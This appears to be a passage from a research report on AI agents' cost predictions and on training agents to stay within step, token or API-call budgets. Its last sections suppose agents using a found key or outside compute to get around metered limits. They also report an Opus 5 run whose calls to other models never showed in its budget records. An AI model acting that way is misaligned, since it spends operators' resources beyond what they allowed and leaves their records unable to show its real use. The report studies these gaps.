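In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of a run.

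Because of these errors, a platform would probably set aside too little if it reserved whatever the agent expected a job to cost. It would be safer for the service to calculate the amount from the job's settings.

Even poor predictions can save money, however. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending a run as soon as the model labeled it impossible would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but would lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Something outside the agent would still have to end the run, because the models continued many doomed runs to the end.

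Training raised a small model's accuracy from 25.5% to about 90% when judging whether it could still finish the puzzle. Even after further training, its predicted ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time, though the same approach reached 78.5% in the warehouse. Skills learned on one task carried over poorly to another.

### Training agents to stay within a budget

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, an October 2026 study from Apple and the University of Oxford, tests whether training can make agents comply with a stated budget. The researchers trained the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. In the main tasks, the agents wrote short programs to use simulated apps. At every turn, they saw their total budget and how much remained.

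The budget was a number of steps, tokens or API calls, and the researchers trained a separate model for each. They compared eleven ways of rewarding the agents, ten of which accounted for the budget. To measure compliance, they let the agents run without a cutoff and recorded how often the agents finished within the budget.

Stating the budget had little effect on its own. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model complied with its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts. Compliance remained weak after training that rewarded only task success. The better budget-based rewards improved compliance substantially for both model sizes, including on budgets not seen in training and on a separate set of assistant tasks. No method achieved perfect compliance across all budgets and settings. The study mostly shows compliance in charts, without exact rates.

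The reward that generally produced the best compliance gave an agent −1 whenever it overspent, even if it completed the task. This made agents more cautious than necessary, and their rate of success within the budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method for each budget. With a milder reward, which gave zero for overspending, the gap was 3.3 points. These rankings are uncertain because most comparisons rest on a single training run per method.

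Cutting agents off at the budget during training worked less well, with an average gap of 7.6 points. The cutoff forces an agent to comply during training, so, as the researchers point out, its compliance isn't evidence that it has learned to stop without a cutoff. For the same reason, an operator who has only seen an agent work under an enforced limit doesn't know whether it would stop without one.

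### Resources the budget doesn't mention

The agents in the Apple and Oxford study knew what counted against their budgets. Agents with a budget of API calls were told that thinking and ordinary code did not count. Agents with a budget of steps were told that each block of code used one step, and that they should put several API calls into a block where possible.

The trained agents followed this advice. With a budget of ten steps, agents trained with three of the budget-based methods made about 1.9 API calls per step, compared with about one for the agent trained only on task success. If an operator had to pay for each call, the agents that complied better with the step budget could have cost nearly twice as much over ten steps. They did nothing wrong, since the instructions recommended it, but a record of their steps wouldn't show the extra calls.

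An agent's compliance with a stated budget is therefore poor evidence of how it will treat other resources. The rewards in this study depended only on the task and one counted resource, so training gave agents no reason to economise on anything else. The tasks also gave them no chance to acquire extra compute. An agent that complied perfectly in these tests might still use a key it found in a file.

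Training of this kind could even make that more likely. In the earlier example with 30 files, a penalty that covered only metered compute gave the agent a reason to order compute from outside. A reward for staying within a token budget could have the same effect if the agent can send its work elsewhere. The study didn't test this.

In the excluded RSIGym run, Opus 5's requests to other models left its balance unchanged, so the budget records alone would have misleadingly shown it well within its $500 limit.
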